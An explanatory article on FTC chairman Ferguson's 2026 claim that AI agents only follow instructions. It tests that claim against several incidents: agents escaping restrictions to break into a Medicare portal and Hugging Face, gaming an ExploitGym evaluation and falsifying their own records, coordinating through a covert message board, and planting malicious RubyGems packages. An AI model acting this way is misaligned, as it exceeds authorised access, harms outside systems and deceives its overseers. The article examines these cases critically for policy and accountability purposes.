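# The FTC chairman's warning that people, not tools, answer for "rogue" AI (September 2026)

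## What Ferguson said in Austin

On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a conference in Austin, Texas, that AI agents are tools, that they had done what someone told them to do, and that whoever wields a tool should bear the consequences. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools so it can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. In the preceding months, several agents had entered outside computer systems without permission, some while companies were testing them. Journalists and politicians had begun calling this "rogue AI", a term with no settled legal meaning.

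The FTC protects consumers and polices competition across most of the American economy. In a written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), it likens itself to a "cop on the beat". It can investigate companies and take them to court, so its chairman's opinion of who answers for an AI agent matters to any company that builds or uses one.

Ferguson was speaking on the second day of Reuters Events' *Momentum AI Austin 2026*, a two-day business conference. The day before, Australia had disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken into a government health portal, and Ferguson was asked about it. He said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", meaning talk of software as though it were a person, for as long as he was chairman. He rejected descriptions of agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires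 of their own", according to the Reuters story carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall, has the longest published text of his answer, including a comparison to a hammer, where the man who wields it bears the consequences.

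### A fact, a principle and a view of the law

Ferguson's answer mixes a claim about what happened, a principle about blame and an opinion about the law. Any one could be right even if the others are wrong.

Ferguson said, in Reuters' paraphrase, that companies have at times portrayed an incident as software escaping human control, but people who later reviewed the audit trails found that the software had done what someone had instructed it to do. An audit trail is the stored record of an agent's instructions, permissions, reasoning and actions. Reuters did not identify any company, incident or review that supports this factual claim, or tie it specifically to the Australian portal.

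Bolt's text is garbled here. It reads "reveals, we'll know, they were instructed", but Ferguson probably said "well, no". He would then be saying that the company claims its agent broke loose, and the record reveals that, well, no, they were instructed. "We'll know" would make the remark a prediction about what some inquiry will find, whereas "well, no" makes it a report on inquiries already finished. Reuters put the reviews in the past, which favours "well, no". That reading is still an inference from the sense of the passage. The video of the session is on YouTube for anyone whose argument depends on those two words.

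Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson as saying that "audit trails tell the real story". The quotation appears in *A view from DC*, an opinion column of 2 October for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but not in any of the passages that Reuters or Townhall quoted. It may come from another part of the session, or Zweifel-Keegan may have condensed what Ferguson said. Reuters confirms the substance, so it is fair to credit Ferguson with the idea but safer to attribute the wording to Zweifel-Keegan.

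The principle that blame falls on the person holding the tool is easy to accept for hammers. But the sentence Reuters quoted is conditional. It says that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, the tool is not the problem. That leaves open who is to blame when an agent, while carrying out an assigned task, takes a step nobody asked for. Suppose a company gives an agent a test inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and the agent finds a way out and completes the test from there. It is unclear whether the agent did what the company told it to do. The hammer comparison does not help much here, because a hammer takes no steps of its own. The principle therefore depends heavily on the claim that the tools were following instructions, and Ferguson named no case to support that claim.

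Ferguson said the US should use the legal tools it already has. The FTC's main tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

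Ferguson's one concrete example was the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches. He suggested that the same authority could reach AI developers, according to the fullest version of the Reuters story, The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*. This idea is much narrower than the hammer comparison. A company that hides a breach wrongs its customers by not telling them, whoever or whatever caused the breach. The one legal route that Ferguson is reported to have named would therefore hold a developer responsible for failing to disclose a break-in, but not, on its own, for the break-in itself.

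Ferguson saw no need for a new statute yet. By Zweifel-Keegan's account, he said that new powers might be worth considering once product liability and consumer protection law had proved insufficient, and that even then nobody should listen only to the established companies about how the government should regulate them. Ten days earlier, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he had questioned the sincerity of AI companies that were asking Washington for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree among themselves to limit AI development.

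### Who wields the tool

Ferguson spoke of whoever wields the tool, but in the quoted passages he did not say who that is. His phrase "they were instructed" does not identify who gave the instructions. With an agent, it could be the developer, the company that builds or trains the model or the agent product; the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems and data; or the user, the person who gives it the immediate task. One company can be all three, as when a developer tests its own agent.

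The press filled the gap with a reporter's inference, which one paper then presented as Ferguson's own point. The shortest version of the Reuters story, CNA's *FTC chair pushes back on treating AI agents as independent actors*, includes his remarks about tools and audit trails but does not mention liability. A longer Reuters version from the same day adds that Ferguson was "suggesting the developers who instruct agents would be the ones liable for harm", which is the reporter's interpretation, not a quotation from him. The Straits Times put that interpretation in its headline but dropped the part about instructing, so that developers in general seemed to be liable. Above the story, the paper also ran a summary, labelled as AI-generated, which said Ferguson "emphasised" that developers should be liable.

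Townhall's summary of Bolt's article instead places accountability with "human operators", a term that could mean developers, deployers or users. A company that sells AI agents and a hospital that rents one could each conclude from the summary that Ferguson was holding the other responsible.

In a smaller discrepancy, CNA describes the recent incidents as involving "unintended and unauthorized access" to data, while The Straits Times omits "unintended". The omission matters because much of the argument is about whether anyone intended the access.

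Reuters had decent grounds for its reading. It described the incidents as arising from tests of agents, and a developer that tests its own agent also gives it instructions. The data-breach example also concerned developers. But Ferguson's record suggests a different reading. In 2024, before he became chairman, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's summary, he argued that the agency overstretched its authority if it punished a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. In December 2025, under Ferguson's chairmanship, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. The FTC explained in its testimony that it had previously brought such cases only where the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that its customer would use the product to violate Section 5.

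The hammer principle here favours the toolmaker. The person who posts the fake review is responsible for it, and the company that sold the software is not, unless it had reason to know. Judging from Rytr and the Austin remarks together, Ferguson's likeliest position is that a developer is responsible when it gives the instructions itself, and is much harder to hold responsible when a customer gives them. This is a reconstruction, because no published quotation from Austin shows Ferguson making that distinction.

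### The standing of the remarks

Ferguson's remarks in Austin, including his answer about agents, were a chairman's public view and have no legal force. The FTC makes rules through a formal procedure with public comment, and it acts as a body by a vote of its commissioners. When a company contests a case, judges decide what Section 5 covers.

The FTC was taking more formal steps on two other subjects discussed in the session. The day before, it had asked for public comment on a possible rule to make online platforms do more against fraudulent advertisements, and Ferguson told the audience that the rules in that market had to be "hyper-clear". He also said the agency was preparing to request data from companies for a published study of personalised pricing, where a seller uses a customer's own data to set the price that customer sees. The reports of the session mention no planned rule or study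 on agents.

Still, Ferguson's opinion is a better guide to what the agency will do than a chairman's usually is. In April 2026 only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, by Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. President Trump had fired the two Democrats in March 2025, and a third Republican had since left for another post. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, observed in a June profile that Ferguson tends to say "I" rather than "we" when he discusses the Commission's actions. Zweifel-Keegan called the Austin remarks the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents, and within a week the press reported that the FTC was investigating AI companies.

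Zweifel-Keegan goes too far, however, in saying that Ferguson's insistence on audit trails "creates a de facto federal standard". On this view, companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. A remark at a conference does not oblige anyone to keep such logs, and a judge would owe it no deference. A careful lawyer may well still tell clients to keep them, which would be good advice.

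Ferguson had set out his general approach to AI five months earlier, before the Senate Commerce Committee on 15 April 2026 (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press). He told Senator Marsha Blackburn that the FTC was enforcing consumer protection law in the field, "but not against AI qua AI", and that it was very important to him that the agency "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". He said that the law did not allow that and that it was for Congress to set the rules. He also called broad early regulation on the European model "a recipe for killing innovation".

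Hughes (2026) reported the testimony the same day in *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*. The headline blurs a distinction that matters to Ferguson, between enforcing the law and regulating. He wants the FTC to enforce the law. "We are law enforcers," he told another senator at the same hearing, and said he was not there to regulate.

Ferguson drew that distinction in both April and Austin: he wanted no special rulebook for AI, and ordinary law for companies that do harm with it. By September, the kind of harm at issue had changed. In April he described AI cases about fraud and false claims. In August, at a policy forum in Aspen, he still said that enforcement had focused on companies whose marketing promised more than their products delivered, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agent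 that gets into somebody else's computers is a different sort of case, because the company may have advertised its product truthfully.

Ferguson's testimony at the April hearing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that existing law is enough. He told the senators that Section 5 was a general statute from the mid-1930s, "not aimed at the modern data economy", and he asked for a national privacy law. In a discussion of product labels, he said that cases about material omissions are harder than cases about false statements. In the simplest case, a company that doesn't disclose a breach has made an omission rather than a false statement.

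In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the provision the agency had long used to recover money for cheated consumers did not authorise it to do so. Ferguson said he had been "imploring" Congress to restore the power since his confirmation hearing. Without it, he said, the FTC generally cannot return money to consumers through a Section 5 case unless a specific rule also applies. A company held responsible might therefore face few financial consequences. In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid over allegations that it had passed users' photos and locations to an outside company against its own privacy policy. Senator Maria Cantwell complained at the hearing that the company paid no restitution or penalty, and that the FTC had simply told it not to deceive people in future.

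## What the agents had been told to do

Several incidents were already public when Ferguson spoke in Austin, one of them in great detail. In each, someone at an AI company had set a task, and an agent had done something the company said it did not intend. Ferguson's claim that the agents "were instructed" is well supported for the tasks but much less so for the break-ins. In the best-documented case, the agents' instructions ruled out the break-in.

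### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian incident, OpenAI's research team had one of its agents research public spending on medicines on the internet, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The work was part of an internal evaluation of what the model could do, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, so OpenAI was the agent's developer, deployer and user.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance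 programme. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. In the United States it was still 18 June, which is the date TechRadar gives.

OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, though the government still treated the breach as serious.

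Neither OpenAI's statement nor the Australian prime minister's suggests that a person told the agent to break in. OpenAI said that its models had been active on several Australian government websites as they "attempted to look up answers", and that they "took actions we did not intend", the Cyprus Mail reported. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent found a way around the portal's blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer".

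The two statements agree more than their tone suggests. In both, the agent was working on a task that people had given it and did something they had not asked for. But Albanese's "no" came from the portal, which does not show that OpenAI had told its agent to respect refusals. OpenAI's "did not intend" is also a weaker claim than "told it not to". Its description of the task doesn't show whether the instructions covered closed systems. If they didn't, the case supports Ferguson's position about as well as a break-in can, because someone asked for an answer and set no limits on how the agent could get it.

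Nobody in Australia noticed the breach at the time. TechRadar reports that OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing what it calls misaligned model activity, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer wanted. The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By then, the records of the agent's run were nearly eight weeks old.

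Another month passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency found the email in a routine sweep the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time, and complained about the delay and OpenAI's choice of mailbox. He also asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

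The press generally reported a delay of 84 days between breach and notice, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using the same country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test in which they had been told to hack. At first sight, this is the incident that best supports Ferguson's view.

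The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent gets a target program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing high-risk hacking. It wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability to design safeguards before release.

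The best evidence of what the agents were told comes from three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and went through about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw in its assigned target and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI had therefore ordered each agent to hack, but only through one flaw in one program.

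Many agents could not comply. The test's makers had mistakenly included programs that could not be broken into through the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that these made up about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym. Agents given these impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and came across one another. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they shared access to an internal store of software packages, and on 8 July some of them turned part of it into a message board. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

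Within hours the agents worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. Submitting one would have earned a perfect score. They didn't submit one because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and some falsified parts of their own records. As part of this effort, they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer.

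On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI's report, agents ran code on 41 production "workers", the units that process datasets for the site. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

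No instruction from OpenAI covered any of this. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another classed the attack as malicious activity to avoid and did not take part. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. They checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so they could have missed a few exceptions, but probably not a general pattern.

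The investigators also looked at why agents joined. They took the 100 agents that entered the attack during its busiest hour for recruits and had an AI tool tag every reason that appeared in each one's written reasoning:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
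| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tool tagged understanding the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags closely, and they think the two leading reasons are often hard to tell apart. Even allowing for many errors, most of the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. Ferguson has a point to that extent, since the attack was a wildly disproportionate way of working on an assigned task.

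The 25 agents that had an assignment from a peer, or a place in the division of labour, complicate the phrase "they were instructed" in a way Ferguson probably did not foresee. Some agents on the board acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. One coordinator, active before the attack began, sent about a tenth of all assignments during the attack. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken such requests for instructions, and one researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. So some of the attackers may well have been following orders, though from other software. If Ferguson's rule is to trace instructions back to a person, that person here is someone at OpenAI who had asked for something else.

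OpenAI has described the agents' actions in two ways. Its technical report calls them unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a statement published on 26 August, calls them "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The first description treats the attack as a result of the task, and the second treats it as a departure from the task. Both can be true, because OpenAI wanted to learn how well its models could hack, while the agents were trying to get a pass recorded. Ferguson's claim fits the test's scoring much better than its purpose.

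Hugging Face found the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's staff began to trace the activity only after an internal alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

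### RubyGems

Two months earlier, on 11 May, agents began uploading large numbers of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. A member of its security team called it a "major malicious attack" at the time, and the service stopped accepting new accounts for several days. Nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI until 11 September, when the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published their findings.

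Their case was circumstantial but good. Willison (2026) lists the main points in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*: many packages had "oai" in their name or author details, the code looked machine-written, and the agents targeted the same sort of files, in the same way, as agents that had taken over a little-used wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, and it then confirmed the RubyGems incident.

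The agents' tasks seem to have been clerical. OpenAI said that the agents generally had assignments such as creating reports or filling out spreadsheets, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The company said they had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* points out that much of that information came from the websites of British local councils, where anyone could have read it.

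The agents' methods were less benign. The researchers found that the agents had run their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a related documentation site, and had tried to steal RubyGems users' credentials. RubyGems found no evidence that its attackers had succeeded, and said it could not determine whether AI agents had written the packages. One agent left a note in its code describing the program as a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs" (Southwark is a London borough). The agent could have written that label without anyone ordering a malicious program, but the label fits poorly with OpenAI's description.

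OpenAI's report on Hugging Face describes a similar problem in the same week of May, in training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on several online documents, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. OpenAI says it had not meant to set an impossible task. If the RubyGems agents worked under a similar restriction, as OpenAI's phrase about using the platform "to access the internet" suggests, then their task required online material that their environment kept them from reaching. An agent in that position could do the task only by getting around the restriction, and someone who reads only the task will conclude, as Ferguson did, that the agent did what it was told.

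Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx understood from people around RubyGems that OpenAI had never told the service it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks either OpenAI's review of its records had still not turned up the attack by September or the company knew and kept quiet, and he considers both bad.

### American government websites

On the day Ferguson spoke, OpenAI announced it had notified "dozens" of organisations whose websites its models might have affected during training and testing. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the company separately confirmed its models had accessed public information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Census Bureau. A spokesperson said most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed so far "involved routine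 research tasks, such as accessing public web content to answer ...".

Metz and colleagues describe events at the SEC and Census sites that were much less alarming than some headlines, which made this sound like another Medicare case. A program that reads a public page to answer a question is doing what its user asked, by means the site offers to everybody. Moon's article (2026) was nonetheless titled *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) said the agents had done so "after going rogue".

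Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched public web archives and scanning records for traces of agents. They published their findings for Transluce, an AI research organisation, on 30 September as *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. They found two crude, failed hacking attempts, one against a civil rights database of the US Department of Education and the other against Canada's national library and archives. They also found agents using government sites in ways the owners had not intended, sometimes in breach of explicit usage policies. These sites belonged to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states. The researchers did not find that an agent had reached non-public information in any of these cases.

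Even the failed attacks, then, were attempts to get data that the agencies already publish. That fits OpenAI's description of mundane research better than the idea that the software had goals of its own. It also shows that giving an agent a harmless task does little to ensure that it uses acceptable methods.

Models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic also got into outside systems during testing, and the company disclosed a fourth such case in September, The Standard reported. Anthropic's further disclosures in October, which involved visa applications and a false tip about a homicide, came too late to be among the reviews Ferguson was describing.

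### Which acts the claim fits

A single incident can include very different kinds of acts, so it makes more sense to classify each act than the whole incident. The classification depends on what the people in charge had ordered or forbidden and what the agent's access let it do.

| Orders and access | Examples | Does "they were instructed" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ordered the act | Attacking the assigned programs in ExploitGym | Yes |
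| Someone ordered the goal and left the means open | Reading public SEC and Census pages to answer questions | Yes, as to the goal |
| Someone forbade the act, but the agent's access allowed it | Using government sites against their stated policies; the agents' message board, with a qualification | No |
| The act went beyond both the orders and the access | Breaking into the Medicare portal, RubyDoc.info and Hugging Face | Only as to the task behind it |

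Ferguson's claim is plainly true of the acts in the first row, but nobody was complaining about those. OpenAI told its agents to attack test programs, and they harmed no outsiders when they did so in the prescribed way. None of the incidents that led to the question in Austin involved an agent following an order to break into somebody else's system.

The second row fits the chairman's view nearly as well. Someone who asks an agent to answer a question from the web has told it to visit websites, even if they name none. If a visit slows a site down or annoys its owner, it is natural to say the software did its job and to complain to the company that sent it.

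The message board is a qualified example because OpenAI forbade it more by design than in words. The company meant the agents to work in isolation, but the permissions they needed to install software also let them post messages, so at the start no agent had to break in anywhere to use the board. The usage policies are a clearer example, though that prohibition came from the websites' owners. The accounts of both cases contain no instruction to perform the forbidden act, so such an instruction can't explain what happened. They do show that somebody failed to limit the agents' access to what the rule allowed.

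The serious cases are all in the last row. The Medicare breach belongs there too, although a defender of Ferguson might move it to the second because OpenAI had asked for spending figures without specifying how to get them. Asking for a figure without prohibiting a break-in is not the same as ordering one. If a research assistant climbed through an office window to get a number, people wouldn't say her employer had told her to do it, even if they also thought the employer should pay for the window. The argument for moving the Hugging Face case is weaker still, because the instructions named the permitted flaw and the permitted target.

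This makes it hard to say which reviews Ferguson had in mind. The two detailed accounts of Hugging Face came out on 26 August, a month before he spoke, and both contradict him on the central act. He may have seen findings that are not public, or he may have meant only that each agent was working on a task a person had set. That is true of the OpenAI incidents described here, and it usefully corrects headlines about software going rogue, but it is a much weaker claim than that someone "tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it".

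The difference does little to help OpenAI, because its report also records what its own staff chose to do. They had trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent, and they ran it with safeguards off. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the package store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day before the first messages appeared on the new board.

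## What the records of an agent's actions can prove

Ferguson cited the audit trail as evidence that agents had followed instructions. A complete trail can often settle whether someone ordered a particular act, but if parts are missing, almost any act can look ordered, because the agent was nearly always working on a task that somebody set.

### Tracing an act

A full audit trail includes the system instructions, which are the standing orders a developer or deployer gives an agent before work begins, and the user's request, which sets the immediate task. It should also list the agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and the permissions that go with them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store that text. The rest of the trail is tool calls, which are the commands the model sends to other software, and their results.

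An investigator usually works backwards from the command that did the damage. They check which credential the agent used and who issued it, then look for any instruction to take that action or not to take it. In the invented log below, an employee of a property firm has asked an agent to look up some rents.

| Time | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | System instructions, written by the firm | Use public sources only. |
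| 09:01 | Permissions, set by the firm | Web browsing; read access to the staff folder |
| 09:02 | User's request | Find last year's average rent in ten towns. |
| 09:05 | Tool calls and results | Opened ten town websites; found nine figures |
| 09:11 | Reasoning | The tenth figure needs a login. The staff folder may have a password. |
| 09:12 | Tool calls and results | Opened the staff folder; found a password; logged in to the tenth town's database; got the figure |

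The visits to the ten websites trace back to an instruction. The employee didn't name the sites, but the agent had to visit some to look up rents. Opening the staff folder traces back to a permission, since the firm let the agent read it but never asked it to look for passwords. Neither an instruction nor a permission covers the login. The firm had said to use public sources, and the database belonged to the town, so a setting on the firm's own system could not authorise the agent to enter it, even though the password worked. The log doesn't show why the firm had that password, so the investigator would have to ask the firm and the town.

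If the log contained only the request and the last line, it would show that an employee asked for ten rents and the agent found ten rents, so the agent would appear to have done what it was told. Ferguson's description fits this shortened log but misses what was wrong in the full one. If only the first line were missing, the case would only be harder to judge, because the log would not show anyone ruling anything out. Readers of the public accounts of the Medicare breach are in about that position.

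The victim of a break-in normally has only the records from its own systems. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, which described the agents' goal as stealing test solutions. When outsiders were later able to read the agents' reasoning, they found that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

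### The Hugging Face transcripts

OpenAI's records contained the reasoning, and the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues indicates how much such records can establish. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's reasoning, commands and results, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

To check that they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched for the point where an agent wrote each one. They found the exact command for 93 and the likely source of six more. They estimate that the transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant traffic, and a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. Some transcripts broke off early or had gaps where a system reset had wiped recent entries. The transcripts also lacked times for individual commands, so the investigators estimated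 them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

That is strong evidence of which agent did what, but the public has weaker evidence of what the agents were told to do. Wijk and colleagues summarise OpenAI's instructions, but OpenAI's own report omits the prompt, the text that set the agents their task, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or rewrite, and OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about this.

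An outsider therefore can't check the wording that bears most directly on whether the agents "were instructed". But the transcripts support the summary. The agents discussed the restriction to one specified flaw at length and went to great trouble to get around it, which would make little sense if OpenAI had let them choose their method.

The investigators' conclusions also depended on which transcripts they had. They had planned a single two-day visit, during which OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, they worked out that this set held only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30 per cent. For a third visit, the company supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that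 more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records the agents had falsified.

All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They saw no agent successfully go back and change the source record, the transcript that OpenAI itself kept, but they can't rule out having missed a case. Agents did edit other logs they could reach, but OpenAI's transcripts didn't depend on those. OpenAI says agents got further into its systems between 13 and 19 July, after the period the inquiry covered.

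The agents tried to create false records showing that they had followed their instructions, to satisfy the scorer they expected. This is awkward for Ferguson because, if they had succeeded on a large scale, an honest reviewer could have read the records and agreed with him. Storing logs where nobody can alter them later is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help if an entry was false when it was written.

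The investigators also checked whether agents had doctored their written reasoning, and found none that had. In this case the reasoning may have been more reliable than the record of actions, but it would be rash to count on that in future cases.

### AI as the reader

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of computing credit that the company provided free. The same model had made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

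The model's analyses contained mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the outlook of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators spot-checked what they could and noticed no outright lies by the model, but they aren't confident they would have caught one.

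A reader with that bias would probably make the agents look better behaved than they were. If any agents had sincerely believed the attack was part of the job, the reader should have found them, but it found none in the samples checked for this. So the bias does little to weaken the finding that the agents knew they were acting outside their instructions.

The investigators also could not question or rerun the main model. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. With access, the investigators could have repeated the test with a plainer instruction, such as an explicit ban on touching outside systems, and seen whether the agents obeyed it. A log records only what happened under the instructions OpenAI used, so it can't show whether better ones would have prevented the attack, which a court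 might well want to know.

### OpenAI's control over the inquiry

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. OpenAI had requested one of these, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts, compared with more than a hundred in the private version.

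Critics said nobody should call such an inquiry independent. They argued that a company that chooses the questions, holds the data and can strike out passages has a great deal of influence, even if it never uses that influence crudely, because investigators who displease it may not get access next time. Some wanted outside investigators to have the sort of access that American air-crash investigators have.

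Wijk and colleagues concede part of this, writing that the risk of putting companies off future inquiries affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They also say that they stand by their conclusions, that they took no payment, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI gave them access again twice, with more data each time, after they pointed out gaps.

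The objection is much stronger for questions about OpenAI's conduct than for questions about the agents' conduct. For what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, the investigators had nearly all the relevant transcripts and a way to test how complete they were. They had no comparable evidence on OpenAI's conduct, because the agreement kept them from examining it. Anyone who thinks the person holding the tool should answer for it needs to know what that person knew and did. Ferguson can cite this inquiry as evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence about how careful OpenAI was.

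### Who has to keep a log

Nobody can carry out this kind of review unless companies keep such records. The "de facto federal standard" that Zweifel-Keegan sees in Ferguson's remarks has some practical force, because a company that wants to tell the FTC that its agent disobeyed instructions will need to produce those instructions, which will be hard without logs.

But no federal rule requires companies to keep instruction-level logs of their agents, and the FTC has shown little interest in writing one. Chris Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rulemaking, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). He said this before the summer's incidents and may have changed his mind, but the news site Forkast reported in July that the FTC still had no guidance specific to agents.

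A standard also needs specific requirements, but the reports of Ferguson's remarks don't mention how long a company should keep its logs or who may inspect them. Zweifel-Keegan's list of what to log omits the model's reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues needed to learn why agents joined the attack.

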